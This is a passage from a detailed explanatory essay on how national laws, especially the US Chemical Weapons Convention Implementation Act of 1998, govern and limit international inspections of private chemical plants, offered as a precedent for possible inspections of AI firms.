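# National laws that limit international chemical weapons inspections of private firms, and what similar laws for AI firms might demand

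## How do international inspectors get into a private chemical plant, and why does it take a national law?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections to check that its members comply. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and now has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the treaty, and its inspectors belong to its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat. Many of the sites they visit are ordinary chemical plants owned by private companies. Those companies are not parties to the treaty, so inspectors rely on a national law that obliges the companies to let them in. A country that writes such a law can also use it to limit inspections, as the United States did in 1998. Governments would face the same choice if they ever agreed to send inspectors into AI firms, which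 makes the American limits and their drawbacks a useful precedent.

### What the Convention bans, and why it reaches civilian industry

Each member state undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it has. Defining a chemical weapon is difficult because industry makes many toxic chemicals for good reasons. The Convention counts as toxic any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Manufacturers turn phosphorus trichloride into insecticides and weedkillers, but a weapons programme can turn it into sarin, a nerve agent. Banning the substance would have stopped legitimate trade, while leaving factories alone would have ignored the obvious place to hide a weapons programme.

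The negotiators chose to define the ban by purpose. Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* explains that a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and quantities that fit that use. Arms control specialists call this the "general purpose criterion", and it covers even compounds that nobody has invented yet. But it is hard to enforce through inspections, because inspectors can measure what is in a tank but not what its owner intends, and no inspectorate could watch every toxic chemical in the world.

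For routine checks, the treaty therefore relies on three lists, called schedules, of toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them). Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and precursors with no significant commercial use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that industry uses in small quantities, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and dyes that can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosphorus trichloride.

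Some plants make no listed chemicals but could switch to making them. The treaty covers these plants through a residual class called "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals", which is roughly every individual compound of carbon that appears on no schedule, apart from a few simple ones such as carbon dioxide. Acetone, a common solvent, is an example. A site must declare itself if it makes more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals a year, or if it has a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in nerve and blister agents. The equipment might be a concern even when the product, like acetone, is not. Tucker estimated that 10 to 15 percent of these plants have machinery flexible enough to make warfare agents or their precursors. By contrast, most Schedule 2 plants could not make a Schedule 1 chemical.

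The thresholds for inspection, the notice and the length of the visit all vary with the class of chemical. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms that expect inspectors, gives these figures:

| Class | Example | A declared site is open to inspection if it handles | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Any amount, at a declared production facility | 24 hours before arrival in the country | No limit |
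| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosphorus trichloride | More than 200 tonnes a year (production only) | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours |
| Unscheduled discrete organic chemicals | Acetone | More than 200 tonnes a year (production only) | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours |

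The lists cover fewer chemicals than the ban does, and they can fall out of date. Soviet chemists invented the novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s, but member states added them to Schedule 1 only through an amendment that took effect in 2020. Using a novichok as a weapon was illegal all along, but for more than two decades factories did not have to declare novichoks they made as scheduled chemicals.

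### One plant, from declaration to report

A British plant that uses twelve tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make dyes, for example, would be open to inspection because the threshold for that chemical is ten tonnes. Each year the firm reports its figures to the National Authority, the government office that every member state must set up to deal with the OPCW. This is a team in the energy ministry in Britain and the State Department in the United States. The National Authority sends the country's declarations to the OPCW in The Hague, which selects sites using an algorithm that weighs the risk from each plant's declared activities and the date of its last inspection. The UK government estimates that a British Schedule 2 site is likely to be inspected every three or four years.

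When the dye maker is due for inspection, the OPCW notifies the National Authority, which telephones the firm at once. Two to four inspectors fly in to a designated airport, with a couple more if they plan to test samples. British officials open the inspection mandate, a document from the OPCW's Director-General that names the site and the aims of the visit. They also check the team's United Nations passports and compare its equipment with an approved list. An escort, usually two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down, stays with the inspectors for the whole visit. Its job is to see that the inspectors get what they are entitled to and to keep them within the bounds of the Convention.

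The inspectors arrive knowing little about the plant, since declarations do not describe manufacturing processes. The firm briefs them for up to three hours and may show them round, and everyone agrees on a plan. The team then walks the site and will want to see the dye production line and its control room, and usually the laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and first-aid room. The inspectors may watch staff run the equipment but do not touch it. If they want a sample, an employee takes it while they watch.

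Inspectors do much of their checking from the firm's records. They use three years of purchase records, invoices, production logs and waste transfers to work out a mass balance, in which the amount of a chemical that came in must equal what went out, what the process used up and what is still in store. Suppose the firm bought 40 tonnes of a chemical over the period, can document 36 tonnes in dyes and waste, and has one tonne in its tanks. The firm has to explain where the other three tonnes went.

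Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors show the firm and the escort a draft report. Both can correct errors and ask for changes to passages containing sensitive business information. Officials check that the team has erased its computers' hard drives and takes no documents without the firm's consent. The final report arrives from The Hague about two weeks later. Minor errors, such as an outdated company name, lead to a request to correct the next declaration. Failure to declare a plant is an "issue requiring further attention". An "uncertainty" is far more serious and very rare. The team records one if it could not complete the mass balance or could not see enough of the site to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. That finding suggests to every other member state that Britain is breaking the treaty, and the firm faces prosecution under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996.

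### Challenge inspections, facility agreements and managed access

The visit to the dye maker is a routine inspection, which checks that the activities at a declared plant match its declaration. The American Chemical Society describes such visits as "cooperative events", and most of them are. Any member state may also request a challenge inspection to settle a question about possible non-compliance by another member state. It can take place at any location in that state, declared or not, and the host gets as little as twelve hours' notice. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, considered challenge inspections the most significant part of the Convention. When the UK government wrote its guide, no state had requested one, although Britain and others had held practice runs.

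Two kinds of arrangements keep inspectors from learning more than they need. A facility agreement is a standing agreement between the OPCW and a state on how inspectors will examine one site. It settles in advance which areas they may enter, which records they may read, how they take and analyse samples, and where confidential papers are kept between visits. Under managed access, the parties agree on the spot how inspectors can check a site without seeing unrelated secrets. Staff may cover equipment with a cloth, log off computers, or remove papers from an office. They may also let inspectors choose any one filing cabinet from a roomful, so that the firm exposes little but cannot know beforehand which cabinet to clean out. The UK government advises firms to use these methods sparingly, because a plant that shrouds everything looks as if it has something to hide, and the firm must still show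 that it complies.

### Why a treaty needs a statute behind it

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds the states that join it, but not private companies. Under Article VI, "each State Party shall grant to the inspectors access to facilities", and governments owe that duty to one another. If the manager of a British dye maker locks the gate, OPCW inspectors cannot force it open or fine the company. They can only report that Britain failed to provide access. Britain therefore needs a legal power to open the gate, or a private citizen's refusal will put it in breach of the treaty. In some countries a ratified treaty automatically becomes part of domestic law, but prosecutors there still normally need a statute that defines the offence and sets the penalty.

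The duty to legislate comes from *Article VII* of the Convention, published by the OPCW, which obliges each state to adopt "the necessary measures" to carry out its obligations. The state must forbid people and companies to do anything that the Convention forbids to states, back the prohibition with criminal law, and extend that criminal law to its own nationals abroad. It must also designate a National Authority and tell the OPCW what laws it has passed. The need for a law that lets international inspectors into private plants follows from reading Article VII together with the duty of access in Article VI, since Article VII alone does not explain how to get them in. In practice, a statute must do four things: compel firms to report, since a government cannot declare what it does not know; give inspectors access; punish those who refuse; and protect the secrets that officials and inspectors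 learn. Britain's act does all four by making it an offence to fail to keep adequate records, to fail to give inspectors sufficient access, or to disclose without authorisation what the government learns.

Many states took years to pass such laws, and some still have not. In 2003 the US government complained in *National Implementation Measures*, a paper for the treaty's first review conference, that only about a quarter of members had laws covering all the key areas. It cited the Technical Secretariat's finding that states without such laws struggled to make accurate declarations of their commercial plants. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 members have reported some implementing law, and 118 have reported full provisions on inspectors' access to facilities, up from 95 in 2013. Governments report this information themselves,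 and some countries without an access law have no plant to inspect. The 2020 amendment to Schedule 1 better shows how much depends on national law. It bound every member on the same day, but five years later the OPCW could confirm that it had taken effect in the domestic law of only 82 members.

Article VII also requires states to legislate "in accordance with [their] constitutional processes". This phrase lets each country fit the treaty to its own courts, police powers and privacy rights, so anyone who wants to protect firms from inspectors would naturally cite it. But it is a weak basis for refusing an inspection altogether, because a state may not use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codified this general rule in 1969.

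### Access against secrecy

One paragraph of the Convention's Article VI grants inspectors access, and the next orders the Technical Secretariat to "avoid undue intrusion" into peaceful chemical activities. The treaty does not define how much intrusion is undue. The closest it comes to a rule is in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex), which lets states take whatever measures they "deem necessary" to protect secrets, provided that they still meet their obligation to demonstrate compliance. A state that withholds something must therefore still show that it is complying.

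Most of the Confidentiality Annex concerns the OPCW's own conduct. The organisation may request only the minimum information it needs, inspectors may not record unrelated information they come across, and reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The Director-General runs a classification system, and staff see confidential material only if their work requires it. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, though the ban on disclosure itself has no end date. A state receives at least 30 days' notice before the OPCW clears an employee to see confidential information about its territory. If something leaks, the Director-General investigates, disciplines the person responsible and, in serious cases, may waive their legal immunity. A special commission hears disputes that involve both a state and the OPCW. But the OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by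 its staff, so a company cannot claim against it if an inspector leaks a valuable formula.

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 (the Implementation Act) gives the Convention force inside the United States, but Congress included five protections for American firms and the government. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2003 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, lists most of them among the act's disputed provisions. If a firm does not admit inspectors voluntarily, they need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection or a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. No sample they collect may go to a laboratory outside the United States. The President may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, although the Convention contains no such right. Confidential business information receives special protection, and a firm that loses secrets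 through the actions of OPCW employees can seek compensation from the US government. Finally, the act exempts certain unscheduled organic chemicals, incidental by-products and waste streams from reporting and inspection.

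## Why did the US Congress add protections that the treaty did not contain?

The five protections shield American firms from a kind of inspection that the United States had once proposed for the whole world. In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that called for short-notice inspections of suspect sites, soon known as "any time, any place" inspections. The main concern was the Soviet Union's large chemical arsenal, but inspectors could also have turned up at an American defence contractor or drug company. The United States eventually dropped the demand and accepted a British alternative, managed access. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Spring, 1996), a brief for the Senate from the conservative Heritage Foundation, called this a concession that helped speed up the negotiations. The treaty that reached the Senate therefore already let a host country hide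 unrelated secrets and even restrict the analysis of samples, but its critics wanted more protection.

### What the opponents feared

One fear was industrial espionage. According to the Congressional Record (1997), Senator Rod Grams of Minnesota told the Senate that the United States should accept no inspectors from states such as Iran, because they would probably be after classified or confidential business information. Spring cited an outside expert, David Evans of Analytic Services, who expected inspections to cost American industry between $20 million and $200 million a year, and more than $1 billion if the treaty's safeguards for business secrets failed. Spring did not explain how Evans arrived at these figures, and the tenfold range suggests that the annual cost was very uncertain.

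Opponents also argued that inspections would be unconstitutional because the treaty would send foreign officials into private premises without a judge's approval. They thought this would violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the Fifth, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves.

Yet many of the same people complained that the inspections were too weak. Spring told the Senate that nobody could adequately verify the treaty, and quoted James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, who had testified in 1994 that he lacked high confidence in America's ability to detect cheating, especially on a small scale. It is hard to satisfy both complaints, because any limit on what inspectors may see in the United States gives other governments a reason to impose the same limit in their own countries, where the United States wants thorough inspections.

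### The price of a vote

The fullest account of the ratification fight is *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, by Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997). All three worked at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, and supported the treaty, so their judgements of its opponents call for some caution, but the sequence of events is well documented.

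The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can block one. Presidents Reagan and Bush, both Republicans, had negotiated the Convention, but Bill Clinton, a Democrat, had to get it through a Senate that Republicans had controlled since the 1994 elections. Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty outright, chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and could hold it there. The first attempt failed in September 1996, when Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, came out against the treaty and the White House withdrew it to avoid losing the vote.

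Seven weeks later Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, so the treaty would enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. The deadline gave the White House a strong argument for a vote, but it also strengthened the bargaining position of the treaty's opponents, who knew that the longer they waited, the more Clinton would concede.

The Senate added protections by consenting to the treaty on conditions that bind the President. It used conditions because Article XXII of the Convention forbids reservations, the declarations by which a state changes or excludes an obligation when it joins a treaty. In January 1997 the White House offered twelve conditions. Helms had just sent the majority leader, Trent Lott, a list of concerns that included the primacy of the Constitution and the protection of confidential business data. In early March he produced 21 conditions he considered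 essential, some of which would have prevented ratification. Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, then bargained with him directly, and by mid-April the two had agreed on 23. Search warrants were among the last issues the negotiators settled.

Many of the concessions Helms and Lott obtained were unrelated to chemical plants. Clinton agreed to merge three foreign policy agencies into the State Department, to seek the Senate's approval for changes to two other arms treaties, and to give Helms's committee a say over the payment of American debts to the United Nations. On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. All 45 Democrats voted for it, while Republicans split 29 to 26 in favor.

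### Four conditions that reached the factory gate

Most of the conditions in the resolution of the U.S. Senate (1997) concern money, intelligence, defence and reports to Congress. Four deal with what inspectors may do at a private firm or what happens if they leak its secrets.

Condition 12 declares that nothing in the Convention requires or authorises any action that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". A commentary in an appendix to the Foreign Relations Committee's hearings treated this as obvious, since no treaty overrides the Constitution and only the United States interprets it. That is correct as domestic law, but other members of the treaty might still worry about the quoted phrase, because it leaves an American court or president to decide how far an inspection can go. The 1969 rule against using domestic law as an excuse would not compel an American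 judge to issue a warrant.

Under Condition 16, the President must tell Congress within 30 days if he finds persuasive information that an OPCW employee wilfully disclosed an American firm's confidential business information and caused the firm a financial loss. If the OPCW's Director-General has not waived the employee's legal immunity within a further 270 days, the United States must withhold half of its annual contribution until he does so or the injured firm is satisfied. Another condition capped that contribution at $25 million a year, so the penalty could reach $12.5 million. Withholding the money could also hurt the United States, since a member that falls more than two years behind on its dues normally loses its vote in the OPCW. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* noted that the senators had anticipated this problem and argued in Condition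 20 that Congress's refusal to pay is beyond the executive branch's control and should therefore not deprive the country of its vote.

Condition 18, which allows no exceptions, required the President to certify before ratification that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis.

Condition 28 required another certificate, this one about warrants. If a firm withholds consent to a challenge inspection, the State Department must obtain a criminal warrant before inspectors can enter. To get one, it must show a judge "probable cause, supported by oath or affirmation", wording that comes almost directly from the Fourth Amendment. If a firm withholds consent to a routine inspection of a declared plant, an administrative warrant from a magistrate judge is enough. The condition has no provision for cases where a judge refuses to issue a warrant.

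Clinton made the required certifications the next day and ratified the treaty four days before it took effect. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to implement the conditions but added that they could not alter the division of powers under the Constitution. This caveat left the President and Senate some room for argument, but it did not help the OPCW, because the US government had now promised its own legislature to restrict the inspectors.

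### From conditions to statute

The conditions bound the President, but Congress still had to pass a law specifying what firms must report and whom they must admit. The agreement that scheduled the April vote also committed the Senate to take up an implementing bill, S. 610, before the end of May. The Senate passed the bill on 23 May 1997.

The House of Representatives instead attached its version to H.R. 2709, a bill to punish foreign companies that helped Iran to build missiles, in November 1997. The Senate approved the combined bill the following spring, but Clinton vetoed it in June 1998 because he objected to the sanctions. The veto also blocked the chemical provisions, so in October Congress placed them in the omnibus spending law that funded much of the government for the coming year. A president was very unlikely to veto the federal budget over a few inspection clauses he disliked.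 Clinton signed the law on 21 October 1998, and its chemical weapons provisions are the Implementation Act.

Another eight months passed before an executive order divided the work among agencies in June 1999. The State Department became the National Authority and coordinated the other agencies, while the Commerce Department took on most dealings with private industry, including collecting firms' reports. By then, the treaty had been in force for more than two years, and the United States had still not submitted its full industry declaration.

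### Who wanted the protections?

Evidence from 1997 suggests that the chemical industry did not push for the added protections, even though they benefit its members. The Chemical Manufacturers Association led a coalition for ratification that included makers of synthetic chemicals, medicines and pesticides. Its lobbyists told senators that the treaty's reporting and inspection rules were acceptable and would not compromise trade secrets. Companies had helped to design and test those rules, and Smithson recounts that they bluntly contradicted politicians who claimed to speak for them.

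Those politicians worked hard to alarm the industry. In July 1996 aides to Helms and Lott invited its representatives to an "informational" meeting and spent an hour telling them that the treaty would bring havoc. Helms also circulated piles of forms that he said companies would have to complete, and industry lobbyists took the much shorter forms they had helped the government design to the same offices. At a hearing in April 1997, the magazine publisher Steve Forbes led a group of witnesses who opposed the treaty and claimed to represent business interests. Only one witness on the panel, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, spoke for companies that would routinely face inspection, and he supported the treaty.

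The National Federation of Independent Businesses, which had more than 600,000 small firms as members, wrote to the Senate in September 1996 of its "serious concern" about the regulatory burden. Opponents of the treaty cited the letter repeatedly. The federation later objected that it had never opposed the treaty, and said it no longer expected its members to be affected. Its original complaint was about paperwork, which warrants and a ban on exporting samples do not reduce. The reporting exemptions in the Implementation Act come closer to addressing that complaint.

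The big companies also had a stake in the Senate's vote. The Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so American exporters stood to lose business if the Senate rejected it. That gave them a strong reason to play down the risk to their secrets until the treaty was approved, and they could also have welcomed extra protection while supporting the treaty. Still, companies that told the Senate their secrets were safe are unlikely to have been the ones demanding stronger safeguards.

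There is more direct evidence about the origin of the ban on exporting samples. Krepon attributes it mainly to the staff of the National Security Council, the President's advisers, who offered it before Republican aides had insisted on it. Smithson, writing in the same volume, gives Senate staff a larger role. She writes that White House staff believed inspectors could settle any doubts on the spot with an American mobile laboratory, while Senate staff insisted on the ban as extra protection for commercial and security information. Neither account traces the ban to a chemical company.

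### Would the Senate have refused without them?

Defenders of the protections can reply that it hardly matters who thought of them. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, and two days before the decision only 56 were secure. On this view, without the conditions the United States would have stayed outside the treaty, the OPCW would have lost the member that was to pay a quarter of its budget, and inspectors would have had no access to American plants. Defenders can therefore argue that some limits on inspections were a minor concession to avoid that outcome.

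There is good evidence for part of this. Dole reversed himself on 23 April and said he would now vote for ratification "because of the many improvements agreed to". His announcement made it politically safer for undecided Republicans to vote yes, and the treaty passed with only seven votes to spare. Grams had warned that he would reconsider his support if the Senate removed any of the 33 conditions then proposed. The case for necessity is strongest for the search warrants, because the two sides argued over them almost to the end and they answered a constitutional objection that many senators took seriously.

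But the Senate removed five of those 33 conditions and still approved the treaty. One of the five would have barred inspectors who came from certain countries suspected of spreading nuclear weapons, which was the most direct answer to the fear of espionage. The Senate removed it by 56 votes to 44. Since only 26 senators opposed the treaty in the end, at least 18 of the 44 who wanted that protection voted for ratification without it. Lott was one of them. He said he was influenced by a letter in which Clinton promised to consider withdrawing if other countries abused the treaty's articles on trade and assistance, a matter unrelated to inspections of American firms. Helms, who had demanded the most, still voted against the treaty.

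The case for the sample ban is weaker still. If Krepon is right, the White House agreed to the ban before any senator had made it a condition of their vote. Smithson adds that staff on both sides turned down suggestions to soften the wording or to put the ban to a separate vote alongside the five contested conditions. The Senate rejected all five, so it might well have rejected the ban too.

The President's right to refuse an inspection and the exemptions from reporting are not among the 28 conditions. Congress enacted them a year and a half after the Senate consented to the treaty, when the United States was already a member. One could argue that senators had the implementing bill in mind when they voted, and Lott boasted in June 1997 that Republicans had "fixed some additional problems" in it. That makes those provisions part of the wider political bargain, but it does not come close to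 showing that the treaty would have failed without them.

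## When do inspectors need a warrant to enter an American plant?

Inspectors need a warrant if the owner of an American plant refuses to let them in. For a routine inspection, the government can get one by showing a judge that the OPCW followed its own rules. For a challenge inspection, it must show probable cause to believe that someone broke the law. The country requesting the inspection may be unable or unwilling to supply the evidence for that. The difference comes from a line of Supreme Court decisions that began thirty years before the Senate voted on the Convention.

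### What the Fourth Amendment asks of an inspector

The Fourth Amendment allows warrants only on "probable cause". In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court decided what this meant for officials who enforce building codes rather than investigate crimes. A San Francisco tenant had refused three times to let housing inspectors in without a warrant, and the city charged him with an offence. The Court sided with the tenant, but it also made such warrants easier to get. As Hersey and Ventura (1998) explain in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, the judge weighs the public need for the inspection against the intrusion, and does not ask whether the particular home probably breaks the rules. On the same day, in *See v. Seattle*, the Court gave businesses the same protection.

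The U.S. Supreme Court next considered federal safety inspectors, in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had entered a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the area where its employees worked. Bill Barlow, who ran the firm, asked whether anyone had complained about it. Nobody had, but the agency's selection process had picked the firm. Barlow refused to admit the inspector without a warrant, and the Court upheld his refusal. The justices reasoned that the Fourth Amendment must cover businesses because British customs searches had particularly angered colonial merchants. The government objected that requiring warrants would burden the courts and give offenders advance warning. The Court replied that most firms would consent to inspections, and that a judge could issue a warrant *ex parte*,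 without hearing from the owner.

The government did not have to suspect Barlow of anything to get such a warrant, which lawyers call an administrative warrant. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (2011), it is enough that a statute authorises the inspection and that the agency follows a plan "based upon specific neutral inspection criteria". The warrant is meant to stop officials from singling out a business through malice or whim, and a plan that picks firms at random does this even when all of them are innocent. The owner also learns from the warrant what the inspectors may examine.

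Inspectors don't need a warrant in a few industries. The Court allowed inspections without one for liquor sellers in *Colonnade* (1970) and gun dealers in *Biswell* (1972), reasoning that anyone who enters such a closely supervised trade accepts inspection as part of it. It later added mines and, in *New York v. Burger* (1987), car junkyards. *Burger* set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, it must need to inspect without warrants, and the law must make inspections certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant.

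Hersey and Ventura considered the chemical industry so heavily regulated that routine inspections raised no constitutional problem, and they left such inspections out of their analysis. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made that position harder to defend. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that let police read a hotel's guest register on demand and arrest an owner who refused. The Court said it had recognized only four closely regulated industries in 45 years, and that hotels, unlike those four, were not intrinsically dangerous. Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, read the decision as narrowing the exception for closely regulated industries.

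The government could still argue for a fifth industry, because a plant that handles ingredients of nerve agents is dangerous in a way that a hotel is not. But *Burger*'s third condition would be hard to meet. American law provides for no more than 20 routine inspections a year across all the country's plants for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals, so an owner may wait decades for a visit, and inspections that rare are hardly regular. The Constitution therefore probably requires some kind of warrant for routine inspections, regardless of what senators wanted in 1997.

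### A routine inspection, step by step

Section 305 of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* sets out the procedure, and the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* still carries the section as Congress passed it. It works with section 304, which covers notice. Once the OPCW announces a routine inspection, the State Department must notify the owner and the manager in writing within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The notice gives the type of inspection, the reason the OPCW chose the site, the dates and times, and the inspectors' names.

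The government must then ask for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". A facility agreement does not weaken this right. Under *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the Commerce Department's rules for firms, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security will go to court if a firm has not agreed within four hours of receiving the notice. Inspections of Schedule 2 plants require 48 hours' notice, so about 38 hours remain to get a warrant if the State Department and the firm both use all their time.

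A firm's consent to an inspection covers any area, item or record that the inspectors need, as well as interviews with staff, but not military technology under export control. The leader of the American escort team decides whether a request is reasonable.

If the firm refuses, the government applies to a federal district judge or magistrate judge, normally *ex parte*. It submits an affidavit, a sworn statement, which must show the following:

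- The Convention is in force for the United States.
- The site has to report under the act and is subject to routine inspection.
- The visit serves the purpose that the Convention sets for that class of chemical.
- The affidavit names the items, documents and areas that the inspectors will search or seize.
- A site for Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals has had no more than one routine inspection that year, and a visit to a plant in the last two classes will not take the national total above 20.
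- The OPCW selected the site by the Convention's procedures. For Schedule 2 it must have considered the risk that the chemical and the plant pose. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals it must have chosen at random, with weight given to geographical balance and to what it knows about the declared sites.
- The affidavit gives the earliest start and the latest finish.
- The visit will not last longer than the Convention allows, unless the firm agrees.

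The government can get an administrative warrant without evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose an American dye maker with a spotless record refuses entry. The government can attach to its affidavit the firm's own declaration, the OPCW's notice and a count of the year's inspections. The judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant once the affidavit covers the required items, so the firm cannot block it by showing that it has done nothing wrong. The judge could still refuse a warrant for a third visit in one year, or for a visit to a plant that the act does not require to report. The OPCW has to respect rules of this kind anyway, so the warrant requirement adds little to verification beyond a day or two of legal work.

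The list has two weaknesses. It describes how the OPCW picks Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants, so if the OPCW changed its method, the government might be unable to swear to that item until Congress amended the law. The act's definition of a routine inspection also excludes the initial inspection of a newly declared site, and the act provides no affidavit for initial inspections. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will seek administrative warrants for both routine and initial inspections, but a firm might contest its power to do so.

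Congress only partly separated these inspections from ordinary law enforcement. No employee of OSHA or the Environmental Protection Agency may accompany the inspectors, which presumably reassured firms that a chemical weapons inspection would not lead to a fine for an unrelated violation, such as a missing guard rail. But an FBI agent must accompany every team. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the use of an administrative warrant, because courts relax the usual standard on the understanding that an inspection is not a pretext for a criminal investigation.

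### Lawful and unlawful refusals

Section 306 makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse entry to an inspection "authorized by this Act", or to disrupt, delay or impede one. Without the owner's consent, the act does not authorise an inspection until a judge has issued a warrant, so the owner can refuse entry before then without a reason. Wilfully refusing officials who arrive with a warrant breaks the law and can bring a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each further day counts as a new violation. A knowing violation is also a crime, with up to a year in prison. A district court can order the firm to comply.

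The Implementation Act adopted this sequence seventeen years before *Patel* required a similar one. The Los Angeles ordinance failed because a hotel owner faced arrest before any neutral person had reviewed the demand. A chemical firm faces no penalty until a judge has reviewed the demand, and the Supreme Court confirmed that a warrant issued *ex parte* is enough. The act also gives a firm subject to a search the right to sue over the act's constitutionality. The version of the bill that Hersey and Ventura examined, S. 610 as introduced in April 1997, would instead have barred courts from issuing injunctions against inspections. They argued that this ban was unconstitutional.

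Two further sections stop the government from requiring consent in advance. Under section 102, nobody can be required to waive a constitutional right for purposes of the Convention to get a federal contract or any other federal benefit. Section 308 repeats the rule for contractors in federal procurement law. An agency may still write a contract that lets it check the contractor's own work. The Pentagon can therefore require a missile manufacturer to admit Pentagon auditors, but it cannot make the company agree to admit OPCW inspectors as a condition of the contract.

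Without these sections, the government could easily have met its treaty obligations at the sites other countries were most likely to suspect. Defence contractors depend on federal money and would probably have agreed to inspections as a condition of their contracts. Gun dealers give a similar sort of consent when they enter a licensed trade. Congress may have thought that a right offers little protection if the government can require people to give it up in order to do business. But the rule could also help a government hide weapons work. The government could place the work with a private contractor, let the contractor refuse consent, and tell other countries that the law prevented it from acting. They could not easily distinguish this from an honest refusal.

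The act requires the President to report to Congress every year on inspections in the United States. The reports must cover the number of inspections, their cost to the government and to firms, the circumstances in which they took place, and any suspected espionage. The act does not expressly require the reports to include how many firms withheld consent or how many warrants the government requested.

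### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

If a firm does not consent to a challenge inspection, section 305 follows the Senate's Condition 28 and requires a criminal warrant. The application must describe the place to search and the things to seize, and give evidence of probable cause to believe that a violation of the act "has occurred or is occurring". Meanwhile, the United States must meet the deadlines in Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex (*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site).

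Suppose that a member state believes a paint company in Ohio is storing mustard agent in an undeclared warehouse. It sends a request to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, the organisation's governing board. The Council has twelve hours to block the request and needs a three-quarters majority to do so. It does not, and the company refuses consent. If everyone uses the full time that the Convention allows, the week goes like this:

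| Time | Hours after landing | What the Convention requires | What it means for the warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 6 a.m. | 12 before | The OPCW has told the United States which site it will inspect | Officials ask for consent, the company refuses, and lawyers begin an application |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | 0 | The inspectors land and present their mandate | The government needs evidence of a violation at this warehouse |
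| Tuesday, 6 a.m. | 12 | The United States starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Officials can watch from a public road without a warrant |
| Tuesday, 6 p.m. | 24 | The United States accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | The application must say which areas the inspectors will enter |
| Wednesday, 6 a.m. | 36 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and may watch exits and take samples | Sampling on private land may already require a warrant |
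| Saturday, 6 a.m. | 108 | The inspectors must have access inside the perimeter | They cannot enter unless a judge has issued the warrant |
| Tuesday, 6 p.m. | 192 | The inspection ends after 84 hours, unless the United States extends it | The warrant must have set a latest finishing time |

The government thus has five days between learning of the site and the final deadline for access. It has much less time for a declared plant. Inspectors must reach the perimeter of a declared Schedule 2 plant within 24 hours of landing, and they enter after a briefing of at most three hours. In the example, they would be due inside by 9 p.m. on Tuesday, 39 hours after the first notice. A judge who hears only one side could still rule in that time, and *Patel* mentions that many states let officers apply for warrants by telephone. Hersey and Ventura, who doubted almost everything else about challenge inspections,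 accepted that four and a half days is long enough to apply for a warrant.

The first legal dispute could arise well before Saturday. As soon as inspectors reach the perimeter, the Convention entitles them to take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water in a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside. They may also inspect departing vehicles, except private passenger cars, under managed access. Section 305 requires the government to "first" obtain a criminal warrant for "any challenge inspection" without consent, with no exception for work outside the fence. The government could reply that the Convention classes these steps as "pre-inspection activities". But the owner of a truck, or of the soil next to a warehouse, could still object to a search.

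### When the evidence is secret or too weak

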